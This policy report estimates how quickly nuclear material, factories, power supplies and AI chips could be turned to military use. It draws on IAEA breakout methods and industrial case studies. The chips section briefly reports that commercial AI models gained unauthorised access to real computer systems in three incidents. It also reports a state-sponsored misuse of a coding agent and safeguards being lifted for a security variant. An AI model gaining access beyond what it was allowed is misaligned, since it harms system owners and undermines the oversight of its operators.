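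Experts also disagree about which figure matters. To turn the material into a bomb it could test, Iran would need a workable design, a shell of explosives to compress the core, a system to set them off evenly, and the ability to cast and machine uranium metal. IAEA reports indicate that Iran has neither a viable design nor a suitable detonation system, and it may lack experience with the metal. Albright and colleagues nevertheless described the 174 kilograms as enough for seven nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, wrote in April 2026 that breakout "does not accurately measure" Iran's nuclear weapons capability. One reason it gave was that the figure covers only declared plants, while Washington had long thought that Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

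The best argument for counting only material is that the evidence is better. Until 2025 inspectors could weigh the uranium and count the installed centrifuges, and governments could publish the result. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the measure was useful for putting numbers on American negotiating goals. Evidence on weaponization is much thinner. Eleven months after an official had put the time at about a year, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that Iran would need "several months". He did not explain his assumptions.

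The analysts who count only material also worry that the rest of the work is easy to hide. Albright and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that Iran was making progress on weaponization out of the inspectors' sight. That is a good reason to watch the material closely, but the material still has to be made into a bomb. A government that wants to know how long it has to react needs an estimate that includes that work, however rough.

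Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, was not surprised that the 2026 war left the estimate unchanged. As far as he knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, stressed that the killing of Iran's leading nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. His institute had concluded that the attacks did particular damage to weaponization, according to The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (2026). Both men can be right, because losing know-how delays a working bomb without removing any uranium.

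Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a different argument, that strikes on Iran's air defences had reduced the danger because Iran could no longer protect its nuclear sites. If bombers can reach a site more easily, others need less time to react and so less warning, even if the conversion takes as long as before.

### Assuming that everything else is ready

The IAEA's conversion times leave out weaponization by assuming that the state has finished it. This assumption comes from the inspection rules that the agency developed between 1988 and 1995, which start from the premise that the IAEA cannot rule out that a state has the means to turn diverted material into weapon parts, whatever else it knows about that state. Inspectors account for nuclear material, which a laboratory that tests explosives with a dummy core may not contain. The assumption is also safer, because wrongly treating a state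 as ready wastes some visits, while wrongly treating it as not ready could mean that the IAEA discovers the diversion after the bomb exists.

The drawback is that the figures can be far too short as forecasts. Iran's 60% uranium is a compound of highly enriched uranium, for which the IAEA allows one to three weeks. If the American estimate of a year for weaponization was right in 2022, the IAEA's figure was 17 to 52 times too short for Iran. The same figure would apply to a country that had never employed a weapons designer. Since the early 2000s the agency has reduced this problem by drawing up a separate inspection plan for each state, which takes account of its nuclear industry and technical skills.

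The same assumption would be more damaging for chips. An observer who assumes that a rival already has a model trained for attack, a list of targets and people to run the operation leaves out nearly all the work, so the estimated conversion time falls to almost nothing. Any large data centre would then count as a weapon. Anyone estimating a conversion time therefore has to state which preparations the owner has completed, and give a reason for each.

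### Finding the fastest route

A state can usually reach the same end point in several ways. The IAEA uses acquisition path analysis to list the plausible sequences of steps by which a state could obtain enough metal for a bomb. One path is to divert used reactor fuel, separate the plutonium secretly at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The analysis is based only on what is technically possible, not on what the state intends. The estimate of conversion time is based on the fastest path, since a state in a hurry would take it.

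Cochran's discussion of used fuel shows how much one extra path can matter. A state with no plant for separating plutonium could build a crude one. Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that this would take four to six months, and that the first ten kilograms of plutonium would follow about a week after the plant started. A study at Sandia Laboratories put the preparation at about eight months with six technicians. A state that already runs a large commercial plant would not need to build anything. Between 0.5% and 1% of the material passing through such plants cannot be accounted for, so Cochran thought the operators could remove a bomb's worth within about a month without the IAEA noticing. The plutonium would already be separated from the fuel, leaving only one to three weeks of work. Cochran therefore wanted the IAEA to drop its figure of one to three months for used fuel in any state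 with even a pilot plant.

Warning time depends on detection as well as conversion time, so the fastest path is not always the most dangerous. If a state could convert a declared plant in three months and others noticed after one week, they would have nearly twelve weeks' warning. If a hidden plant took eight months but escaped notice for seven, they would have only one month. This may be why the US government thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant, although its declared ones were ready to run. A list of paths should give a detection time beside each conversion time, and rivals should prepare for the path that gives them the least warning.

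### How centrifuges removed a delay

For decades the main way to enrich uranium was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. Each barrier separates the isotopes only slightly, so a plant needs a very long chain of barriers and holds a great deal of gas. When the operators change the settings to make weapons-grade uranium, the gas throughout the chain has to settle into a new balance before the plant reaches full production. Marvin Miller, whose work Cochran quotes at length, estimated that this takes months in a plant that makes reactor fuel. A centrifuge separates the isotopes much better, so a centrifuge plant has a shorter chain, holds less gas and settles in hours.

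Rearranging a centrifuge plant does not have to take long either. European plants of the Urenco design have many independent groups of centrifuges, and operators can feed the product of one group into the next until it is enriched enough. Russian plants work as one large group, and operators can change the product by switching valves from the control room.

Centrifuges also made enrichment easier to hide. Miller estimated that a plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year, the size in the first table, would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts and occupy about 500 square metres. A diffusion plant of the same capacity is much larger and uses far more electricity. Centrifuges also run under vacuum, so a leak mostly lets air in and releases little uranium for outsiders to detect. The change of technology therefore reduced the warning time both by shortening the conversion and by lengthening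 the detection time.

Inspectors have recovered some of the loss since 1995 by collecting and analysing dust inside enrichment plants, where a few particles can reveal that a plant has made highly enriched uranium. This works only where inspectors have access. It also cannot show whether a plant makes more reactor-grade uranium than its operators declare. They could send the excess to a hidden plant that finishes the enrichment.

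The months of settling time in diffusion plants were an unintended safeguard, a side effect of a clumsy process. They disappeared when operators switched to a better process, which the savings in electricity alone justified. (Some treaties impose delay deliberately, for example by allowing a navy to convert certain ships only later.) An estimate that relies on a technical delay therefore needs a date and a description of the equipment, and someone has to repeat it when the equipment changes.

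### Three end points for chips, power and factories

No inspectorate has agreed on how much computing power is equivalent to the material for one bomb, or on when an AI system counts as a weapon. The IAEA's definition is still a useful model because it specifies the starting material, the finished product and the preparations the state has already made. The table does the same for three uses of chips, electricity and factories. The person making the estimate has to supply each "stated" quantity in the table, which corresponds to the IAEA's 25 kilograms.

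| End point | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | The owner already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack campaign | the owner moves the first chips from civilian work to the attack | AI systems can attack a stated set of targets and keep attacking them | a finished model that can find and exploit software flaws |
| Volume production of weapons | a factory starts to retool | it delivers a stated number of working weapons each month | a tested design |
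| Training a more capable model for attack | the owner moves the first chips to the training run | the finished model passes a stated test of attack skills that the owner's earlier models failed | the chips, the power and the training data |

For a factory, conversion time ends when weapons leave the line at a stated, steady rate. A workshop can often build a single drone or missile long before a production line can supply an army, and a rival who mistakes the prototype for mass production will react too early. The stated rate also has to fit the threat, since a hundred drones a month might worry a small neighbour but matter little to a large one.

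A newly trained model is closer to weapons-grade uranium than to a bomb. Its owner still has to install it on enough chips, connect it to the tools it needs and direct it at targets, so the time to an attack is the training time plus the time to set up the campaign. An owner whose existing model is good enough can skip training, which makes the conversion time of the same data centre much shorter.

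## Factories and electricity supply

Past conversions give some idea of how long a factory takes to switch from civilian goods to steady weapons production. The useful dates in each case are when the decision was made, when the first product was finished and when volume production began. It also helps to know which step delayed the rest.

### The American car industry in the Second World War

In December 1940, a year before the United States entered the war, the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using Detroit's idle machines and know-how for war production. The decision to convert the whole car industry came only after Pearl Harbor, according to an article in the archive file *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942). Car production stopped in February 1942. *Automobile and American Life* (2015), a blog on car history, quotes the historian Bernstein's finding that the industry kept resisting conversion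 even after Pearl Harbor. In March 1942, Reuther and the president of General Motors, C. E. Wilson, were still arguing in public over whether the industry had converted as fast as it could, according to a newspaper report in *Debate; Reuther Plan*. American arms output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944 (*Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*), about two years after car production stopped.

Fourteen months passed between Reuther's proposal and the end of car production. Reluctance caused this delay, and conversion time is measured only from the start of retooling. Rivals should not count on a similar delay, because a government that already has the legal powers and a list of plants could order the conversion in a day.

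It is less clear how much of the old equipment could be reused. Geschelin (1942), in *CONVERSION for WAR*, described car plants switching to war equipment with virtually no new machine tools. But the new parts were much harder to make. The connecting rod of an Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations, against 25 for the rod of a Cadillac car engine. The crankshaft took 80 operations instead of 62, and the Allison's cylinder block had 17 pieces where the Cadillac's had one. If every operation took equally long, machines that had made 100 car rods a day would have made about 27 aircraft rods, so a plant could keep nearly all its machines and still lose most of its capacity.

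Evidence from later in the war suggests that much of the equipment for making cars did not survive the conversion, or at least was unavailable. Time's *AUTOS* reported Wilson's estimate that by the following January General Motors would have only 17% of the machine tools it needed to reach half its prewar output. He had a motive to sound gloomy, since the carmakers had invited reporters to Detroit to dampen hopes of an immediate return to civilian production. But his estimate is consistent with Geschelin's account, because lathes and milling machines can cut many kinds of part, while the dies that stamp one car's body panels are useless for anything else.

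Geschelin considered production know-how the industry's main contribution. Automobile and American Life also quotes the historian John Rae, who judged that carmakers produced more goods for the war, and a wider variety of them, than any other industry. Many of these products were new to them, including artillery, machine guns and fire-control systems.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, is the most famous product of that conversion, although Ford built it new rather than converting a factory. The engineers and their methods came from the car business, but nearly everything else was new. Workers cleared the land on 28 March 1941, according to the History channel's website. The Ann Arbor District Library dates the ground-breaking to 18 April, five weeks after Ford received its first contract, which was for sections of the B-24 bomber.

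Ford's engineers first spent four months redrawing the aircraft for mass production, turning out five miles of blueprints a day, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*. Nine hundred people then worked day and night designing the tooling. The bomber needed more than 30,000 stamping dies, as many as eight or nine car model changes would require. Even so, the first Ford-built B-24 left the line within 14 months of the ground-breaking, or about 15 months after the contract.

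Volume production took far longer. The Army had issued eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and further changes slowed or stopped production after the plant opened. The plant also needed more workers than the area could supply. Planners had assumed that workers would commute, and the first temporary family apartments nearby opened only in August 1943. That month the Army Air Forces confronted Ford over its repeated failure to meet the schedule.

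Ford's staff meanwhile made the aircraft easier to build. They replaced some riveted parts with castings and swapped soft metal dies for hard steel ones, which proved more precise and lasted longer, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. In April 1944, 37 months after the contract, two nine-hour shifts completed 453 bombers in 468 working hours, about one an hour. Employment peaked at 42,506 in June 1943 and was a third lower by June 1944. The fall came partly from experience and partly from subcontracting some of the work, which Ford had agreed to do in April 1943.

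Ford therefore built its first bomber well before the halfway point between the contract and the peak rate. It must have passed 100 bombers a month well before April 1944, so a neighbour that felt threatened by that rate would have had less than 37 months to respond.

Willow Run also does not fit the assumption that the owner already has a tested design. The B-24 was already flying when Ford agreed to build it, but its design kept changing, and each change could make finished tooling obsolete. A state that freezes a design and accepts a slightly worse weapon can convert faster than Ford did.

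### Ventilators and small drones

The shortest lag was for a much simpler product, the ventilator. In March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, General Motors agreed to help Ventec, a small ventilator manufacturer, multiply its output. They used a General Motors electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Hospitals received the first machines in mid-April, about a month later, and the partners completed a federal order for 30,000 by the start of September. Their hardest task was getting several hundred different parts from suppliers in large numbers.

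Ventec already had an approved design and knew how to build it. The ventilator was small enough for people to assemble at benches, so the plant needed no giant dies or new building. General Motors mainly contributed space, purchasing power and people, all of which it could redirect within days.

Many drones are closer to ventilators than to bombers in how quickly a factory can switch to making them. In July 2023 Russian state television showed workers assembling Lancet attack drones in a former shopping centre, and much of Ukraine's drone output comes from workshops that assemble bought motors, cameras and flight controllers. Almost any clean hall with electricity will do. Retooling a factory for such weapons therefore gives rivals little time to react, and production is more likely to be limited by the supply of parts, explosives and trained workers.

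### German rail and car plants since 2025

Converting factories to make heavy military equipment is still slow. In February 2025, the Franco-German tank maker KNDS and the train maker Alstom announced that KNDS would take over Alstom's rail plant at Görlitz, on the Polish border, where KNDS expected to keep 350 to 400 of the roughly 700 employees (OKdiario, *Goodbye to trains*). About sixteen months later, KNDS presented the fortieth armoured cabin for a German army transport vehicle (Singsit, 2026, *KNDS unveils 40th GTF 3 cabin as Görlitz site conversion advances*). By then it had refitted more than half of the plant's 70,000 square metres (Forsal.pl, *Były pociągi, są czołgi. Błyskawiczna transformacja zakładów na granicy z Polską*). The plant was making hulls and turret housings for the Leopard 2 tank and modules for the Boxer armoured vehicle, and preparing to make hulls for the Boxer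 and turret housings for the Puma.

This was fast for a peacetime business, helped by the large halls, heavy cranes and people able to weld thick metal that Görlitz had as a rail plant. But the plant makes components, which other KNDS sites turn into vehicles, and even the cabins go to Munich for painting. By June 2026 KNDS had spent about €100 million on the conversion and employed 300 people there, and it expects to reach full capacity only in 2029, according to dpa-AFX's *KNDS-Aktie*. That would be about four years after the announcement, but the timetable partly reflects the pace of peacetime orders, so a government in a hurry could probably shorten it.

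Volkswagen's plant at Osnabrück is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the company agreed on a possible sale with the state of Lower Saxony and the investment firm Aurelius Capital, according to Evertiq's *Volkswagen's Osnabrück plant to be converted into defence manufacturing hub* (2026). The buyers want to start by working with Rafael, an Israeli arms company, and may make air-defence systems and components, according to Antena 3's *Volkswagen oprește producția de mașini într-o fabrică celebră din Germania*. The agreement should protect about 1,400 of the 1,800 jobs. Car production will continue until summer 2027.

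Ekovitrin's *Alman Otomobil Devi Volkswagen İsrail İçin Silah Üretimine Başlayacak!*, citing British newspapers, had reported in March that arms production could begin 12 to 18 months after a deal. If the September agreement counts as the deal, production could begin between September 2027 and March 2028. This is only a forecast, and it covers the first product rather than volume production, but it is close to the time KNDS took at Görlitz.

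More conversions may follow because the car industry has spare capacity. Antena 3 also reported that KNDS was discussing building armoured vehicles at a Mercedes plant in Ludwigsfelde, south of Berlin, and that the French parts makers Forvia and Valeo were entering the military drone market. An idle plant with its workforce still in place is easier to convert than a busy one, since nobody has to give up civilian sales. Reuther made the same point about Detroit in 1940.

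### A factory designed for quick changes

Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, wants to skip the slow stage. It announced its Arsenal-1 factory in Ohio in January 2025 and began production there in March 2026, ahead of its target. The first aircraft, a jet-powered combat drone named Fury, came off the line on 27 July, 557 days after the announcement, according to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury autonomous aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*. That is about 18 months, three more than Ford needed for its first bomber.

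The flexibility comes partly from the product's design. Stone (2026), in *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days*, reported that Anduril's designers chose aluminium over titanium, used composite techniques from pleasure-boat building and picked a business-jet engine that already had a supply chain. Parts like these need fewer special tools, and more civilian suppliers can make them. The design was also well advanced before the Ohio line delivered anything. Two weeks earlier, a Fury had fired an inert missile at a simulated target in an Air Force test, according to Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026).

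So far Anduril has shown that it can open a new plant quickly and build an existing design there, but not yet that it can build in volume. The manager of the Fury line said that three shifts could build up to 12 aircraft a month, as quoted in WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026), but the plant then had about 140 workers and one finished Ohio-built aircraft. The main hangar was incomplete and a second building was an empty shell, according to WVXU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026). Anduril had expected about 250 employees by the end of 2026 but already had more than 300 in October, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026).

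Anduril has promised quick changes between products, but as of July the plant had not had to make one, because the Fury was its first product. Anduril told Stone that by the end of 2026 the site would also make an interceptor called Roadrunner, the Barracuda family of cruise missiles and a classified product. Starting all three on time would show that Anduril can add production lines quickly. It would be weaker evidence of how long one line, with the same people and machines, takes to switch from one weapon to another, which is the figure that matters for conversion time.

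### Electricity needs equipment at the other end

Electricity can switch from one use to another within seconds. If a steelworks shuts down, other customers on the same grid can use the power it was drawing. A 2025 Texas law requires customers that connect after that year and draw more than 75 megawatts to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off remotely.

To use the freed power, the new user needs a line with enough capacity, a substation, transformers to lower the voltage, and machines to run. An arms plant that already has all of these can add a night shift the next day, while an empty field next to a power station may need years. The delay in switching electricity to a new use is therefore the time it takes to get the equipment in place, and a rival can learn little about that from total generating capacity.

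Cryptocurrency mines make it possible to measure this lag. A bitcoin mine consists of buildings full of computers that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle to win bitcoin. Their chips can do only bitcoin's calculation, so they are useless for AI. But the land, the grid connection and the contract with the power company are as useful to an AI data centre as to a mine. A mining company that switches to AI keeps its electricity supply but has to replace nearly everything that uses it, so its conversion time is roughly the lag that remains when power is no obstacle.

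Core Scientific's *Form 10-K*, its annual report, describes the American company's shift from cryptocurrency mining to AI computing. At the end of 2025 the company had ten sites with about 1.4 gigawatts of grid capacity and was operating about 151,000 mining computers. Its first AI contract, signed in February 2024, was for 16 megawatts in Austin, Texas. The customer was CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and had raised its total order to about 590 megawatts by early 2025.

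The buildings needed drastic changes. Ordinary business computer racks draw 5 to 15 kilowatts each, while AI racks need 50 or more, increasingly exceed 100, and often require liquid cooling. Core Scientific committed to demolishing some of its assets but failed to write them down. Its *Form 10-Q/A*, a corrected quarterly report, states that this error overstated the company's property by about $127.3 million as of March 2025.

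### The conversion at Denton

The largest of these sites is at Denton, north of Dallas, where the company has 394 megawatts of grid capacity. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists a plan to convert the mining buildings into data centres from 1 November 2024 to 29 December 2025, at an estimated cost of $635 million. Rain and wind in the summer of 2025 kept contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days and delayed completion by several months, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025).

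The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) reports that CoreWeave had more than 16,000 GPUs running at the Denton, Texas, site by mid-January 2026. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, based on satellite images and company disclosures, lists 262 megawatts of computing equipment there by July 2026. The lag was thus about 14 months to the first large batch of chips and at most 20 months to nearly full size. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $9.9 billion, presumably most of it for chips. By these figures, the registered building work accounted for about 6% of the cost but most of the time.

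Core Scientific says a conventional large data centre takes 18 to 24 months or longer from choosing the site to switching on the power, not counting the wait for a grid connection. Denton took 14 to 20 months despite bad weather. Reusing the old site therefore saved only a few months of construction. The larger benefit was avoiding the wait for a grid connection.

A purchase in August 2026 suggests what skipping that queue is worth. Core Scientific paid $444.3 million for a company that owned about 40 acres beside Core Scientific's site at Muskogee, Oklahoma, along with a substation and agreements for up to 440 megawatts, according to In Bitcoin We Trust's *A Bitcoin Miner Sold 3,374 BTC and Kept Just 32*. That is about $1 million per megawatt, excluding computers. The seller would get another $40 million, at the same rate, if a further 40 megawatts of firm capacity became available by the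 end of the year.

CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027* reported that Core Scientific was billing for 485 megawatts of AI capacity across all its sites by the end of September 2026, had about 100 more in final testing, and planned to stop mining in December. Nearly all the capacity CoreWeave ordered will have taken about three years to deliver, counting from the first contract. Smaller sites were not much quicker. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* records that a former Bitcoin mine in North Carolina delivered its full 65 megawatts only by May 2026.

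The slowest step differs from site to site. At Denton it was construction. More generally, Core Scientific reports a shortage of electricians and waits of 12 to 18 months or longer for transformers, switchgear, generators and cooling equipment. In early 2026, IREN, another mining company, had finished fitting out its building at Prince George in Canada but was waiting for the rest of its GPUs, its managers said on an investor call transcribed by Equibles.

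Conversion takes less work when the new chips suit the existing halls. In May 2026 IREN (2026) announced a $3.4 billion contract to run air-cooled GPUs in 60 megawatts of existing data centres at Childress, Texas, with capacity building up from early 2027. Air cooling avoids the plumbing that denser racks require. If IREN keeps to this plan, operation will start about eight months after the announcement, roughly half the lag at Denton.

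All of these companies were converting openly, for paying customers, to produce commercial computing rather than a weapon. Their conversion times show how fast an owner can turn a power supply into AI capacity. They do not apply to an owner whose AI chips are already running, because nothing physical has to change.

### What makes the lag long or short

The lags in the table start from the date in the second column. The date for Osnabrück depends on a sale that the parties have not completed.

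| Case | Decision or start | First output | Volume output | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car industry | February 1942, end of car production | varied by plant | about 2 years (peak of national arms output) | the decision itself |
| Willow Run bombers | March 1941 | about 15 months | 37 months (453 a month) | tooling, design changes and labour |
| Kokomo ventilators | March 2020 | about 1 month | under 6 months (30,000 in total) | supply of parts |
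| Görlitz tank parts | February 2025 | 40 cabins within about 16 months | about 4 years (planned) | refitting and hiring in stages |
| Osnabrück air defence | September 2026 | 12–18 months (forecast) | no date | completing the sale and ending car production |
| Arsenal-1 combat drones | January 2025 | 18 months | up to 150 a year, not yet shown | building the plant |
| Denton AI data centre | November 2024 | 14 months (16,000 GPUs) | at most 20 months (262 megawatts) | building work |

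Starting with an existing building seems to have saved little time. Ford and Anduril started with bare land and had their first aircraft after 15 and 18 months. The projects at Görlitz and Denton took about as long, although they started with working industrial sites. The sample is small, and Ford worked with a wartime urgency that KNDS lacked, so converting an old plant might still be faster than building a new one if both were equally urgent. But a large hall is among the easier parts of a factory to build. Tooling, electrical equipment and skilled workers take longer to obtain, and an old building does not necessarily come with them.

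The product matters more to how long a factory takes to reach peak output. A bomber that required thousands of dedicated dies took three years, and a ventilator that people could assemble by hand took a few months. The data centre avoided the usual slow climb after the first unit and reached full size soon after its first chips were installed. Once a hall has power and cooling, the owner fills it with identical racks that someone else has built and tested. In a weapons plant, workers and suppliers have to learn the job, so reaching volume production can take longer than all the earlier stages.

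How far planning shortened these lags is hard to measure, because none of these cases has a comparable project that went ahead without planning. At Arsenal-1, the local county had spent 20 years preparing sites for manufacturers, and Anduril had designed the Fury for mass production from the first prototype. Ventec's finished design probably saved more time than anything General Motors did. At Denton, the owner had secured the site's power years earlier for another purpose. In each case, somebody had completed a slow step before the measured period began. Designers can go further and plan for conversion from the outset, as some have with merchant ships and airliners. General-purpose robots and AI planning might also shorten the tooling stage.

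Suppose transformers take 15 months to arrive and crews then need five months to install and test them. An owner who orders them on the day of the decision needs 20 months, while one who already has a set in a warehouse needs five, provided the halls are ready. If others take two months to notice and ten to respond, they have time to stop the first owner but not the second.

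## Chips and the AI systems that run on them

AI chips that are already running can take on a new job as soon as someone loads different software, whereas a factory or a bitcoin mine first needs new tooling, transformers or buildings. How long the owner of the chips then needs to gain an offensive capability depends on whether the goal is a cyberattack campaign, a more capable model for attack, or large numbers of weapons.

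### A cyberattack campaign needs no new hardware

The estimate for a cyberattack assumes that the owner already has a finished model that can find and exploit software flaws. Such a model may also serve ordinary customers. The American AI company Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and the general-purpose Fable 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while Mythos goes only to vetted organisations, such as those that defend networks. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Fable's safeguards block most cybersecurity tasks. When Anthropic launched an earlier pair in June 2026, it described Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 "with the safeguards lifted in some areas".

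The company can therefore turn a general assistant into a security specialist by changing its safeguards and deciding who may use it. Its published test scores suggest that this applies to cheaper models too. With the safeguards off, its everyday model, Opus 5.5, scored 81% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 90% for Mythos 5.2. These safeguards can restrain customers, but they can't restrain the company, which can remove them, or a government that can order it to do so.

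Putting a different model on the chips takes minutes at most. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay for a large model that occupies eight GPUs at the Chinese company Ant Group. A cold start took just over four minutes. If the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) were already in the server's ordinary memory, the model was running again in about four seconds. An owner can switch thousands of these eight-GPU groups at once. Since warning time cannot exceed conversion time, even an observer who noticed the switch immediately would have only minutes of warning.

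A campaign may also need few chips. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek gets about 6,800 tokens (word fragments) a second from one Huawei chip while giving each user 212 a second, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. One chip can therefore serve about 32 users at once, and a thousand AI agents writing at once would occupy about 31 chips, plus some more to process their instructions. DeepSeek's figures are for a fairly small model, but even if a model good enough for the attack needed ten times as many chips, the thousand agents would use only about 0.3% of a fleet of 100,000.

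The owner might not have to take those chips from anyone. Shi and colleagues studied a week of traffic on 1,100 GPUs that served lightly used models, and calculated that the operator could have lent out about 38% of the GPU time without missing a loose target for response times. About 3,000 other GPUs held models that no customer was using. The 38% is an idealised upper limit, and busier services have less to spare. Still, the conversion time for a cyberattack starts when the owner moves the first chips from civilian work, and in a fleet like this one those could be idle chips.

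Attackers can also rent what they need. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Ordinary customers were using the same commercial service at the time. A notice published alongside Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* mentions three incidents that were not attack campaigns but in which commercial Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company reported them on 30 July.

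Any delay before a campaign must therefore come from work that does not involve the chips, such as choosing targets, finding ways to reach them and organising people to use the results. That work could take months, or the owner could have finished it years ago. An inventory of hardware does not show which is true, so for this end point the chips' conversion time cannot substitute for the distinguishability of forts and tanks.

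### Moving chips from customers to training

Training a more capable model takes many more chips than a campaign does, and the owner may have to take them from paying customers. This would have been awkward a few years ago when, according to *Aryl* (2022), a paper on managing GPU clusters, the industry kept separate clusters for training and inference and usually gave inference the weaker GPUs. The inference clusters were less than 40% busy for long stretches because customers' demand rose and fell over the day. The paper proposed lending their idle servers to training in the quiet hours and taking them back when demand returned.

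DeepSeek was doing something similar by 2025. In a text reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek explained that all its servers ran models for customers during the busy daytime hours, and that it moved some of them to research and training at night. It handled customers' requests on Nvidia H800 GPUs, using the same number formats as in training. An outsider who saw its chips move from serving customers to training would have been seeing a nightly routine.

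Newer training methods mix the two kinds of work even more closely. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, is inference. *TIDE* (2026) describes a system in which GPUs that finish their share of the rollouts start training while others are still generating, so a GPU can switch from inference to training within a single step of the run.

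Distance is a more serious obstacle. *ROSE* (2026) explores using customer-serving GPUs for rollouts, but these may be in a different data centre from the training cluster, with a link of only 10 to 200 gigabits per second between them. A model with 500 billion parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 4,000 gigabits. Sending an updated copy takes 20 seconds on the fastest of these links and nearly seven minutes on the slowest. That delay is often acceptable for rollouts, because the GPUs work for some time between updates. Delays are a much bigger problem in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, because the chips have to combine their results at every step.

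The largest recent transfer of chips was from training to inference. Elon Musk's AI business had built the cluster at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre to compete at the frontier of AI. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the data centre's capacity, more than 220,000 GPUs, and expected access within the month. SpaceX described the capacity in a stock-market filing as building up over May and June (quoted in Willison, 2026), so the change of user and purpose took about two months.

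Moving them back would be harder. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* relays an analysis by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities. Colossus 1 contains three generations of Nvidia GPUs, and during training the faster ones must wait for the slower ones at every step. The cluster reportedly achieved 11% of its theoretical speed, while Meta and Google typically reach 40% or more. Mixing generations slows inference much less because the chips do not have to stay in step. The contract would also delay a move because either side must give 90 days' notice to end it, though a government in a hurry could set it aside.

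### How long the training itself takes

Once the chips are free, the training run is the main source of delay. The American company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that pretraining took 21.9 days and reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs took about four weeks. The total is about seven weeks, excluding data preparation, an intermediate stage and final tests.

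A common rule of thumb gives the time for other numbers of chips:

Pretraining time ≈ 6 × N × D / (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 GPU can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. The table shows how long H100s would take to pretrain a model like Beam.

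| Number of H100s | Share of peak speed | Pretraining time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% | 48 days |
| 10,000 | 11% | 35 days |
| 10,000 | 40% | 10 days |
| 50,000 | 40% | 2 days |

The last row is optimistic, because spreading one run over more chips makes it harder to keep them all busy. But more chips still shorten the run, just as a larger stock of uranium shortens the remaining work. A mixed cluster like Colossus 1 takes almost four times as long as a uniform one, but its owner can make up for that with four times as many chips. A conversion time for training is therefore valid only for a stated number of chips.

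Conversion ends when a model passes a test of attack skills that the owner's earlier models failed, so copying Beam may not be enough. A run with ten times as many operations would take 97 days on 10,000 H100s. The resulting model might still fail the test, in which case the owner would have to change something and try again.

An owner can also save time by skipping pretraining and using reinforcement learning to improve a finished model in the skills it needs. Reflection found that Beam kept improving as more computing power was spent on this stage, with no sign of levelling off after four weeks. Tom's Hardware reported that a team led by Huawei had done further training on DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model with a cluster of at least 1,000 Huawei chips. The estimate should use this shorter path, for the same reason that the IAEA looks for a state's fastest route to a bomb.

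A reasonable range is therefore a few weeks to a few months. This is the only one of the three end points where computation itself causes a delay worth measuring. If a run takes seven weeks and others notice after two, perhaps from the network traffic between the chips, they have five weeks' warning. That may be enough time to put network defenders on alert, but it is far too little for the kind of diplomacy that took three years to produce a Security Council resolution on Iran.

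### Weapons production needs more than computing power

A data centre can help engineers design a weapon, plan the tooling and organise the supply of parts, but a factory still has to machine the gun barrels and fill the shells with explosive. The data centre can therefore save no more time than the planning would have taken.

Willow Run illustrates the limit. Ford's engineers spent their first four months redrawing the B-24 bomber for mass production. If a data centre had done this work in a day, the first bomber would have appeared about 11 months after the contract instead of 15, and the plant would have reached its peak rate after about 33 months instead of 37. These estimates assume that computing power would not have shortened tooling or worker training, and whether AI can do that is a separate question. The definition of this end point also assumes that the owner already has a tested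 design, so the computers would have even less to do.

The owner also cannot put a data centre's chips into the weapons. A single H100 draws up to 700 watts, far too much for a small drone. A drone factory needs a steady supply of much smaller processors, and a million accelerators do not help it get them. The conversion time for this end point is therefore still the time it takes to convert the factory.

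### From general chips to chips with one function

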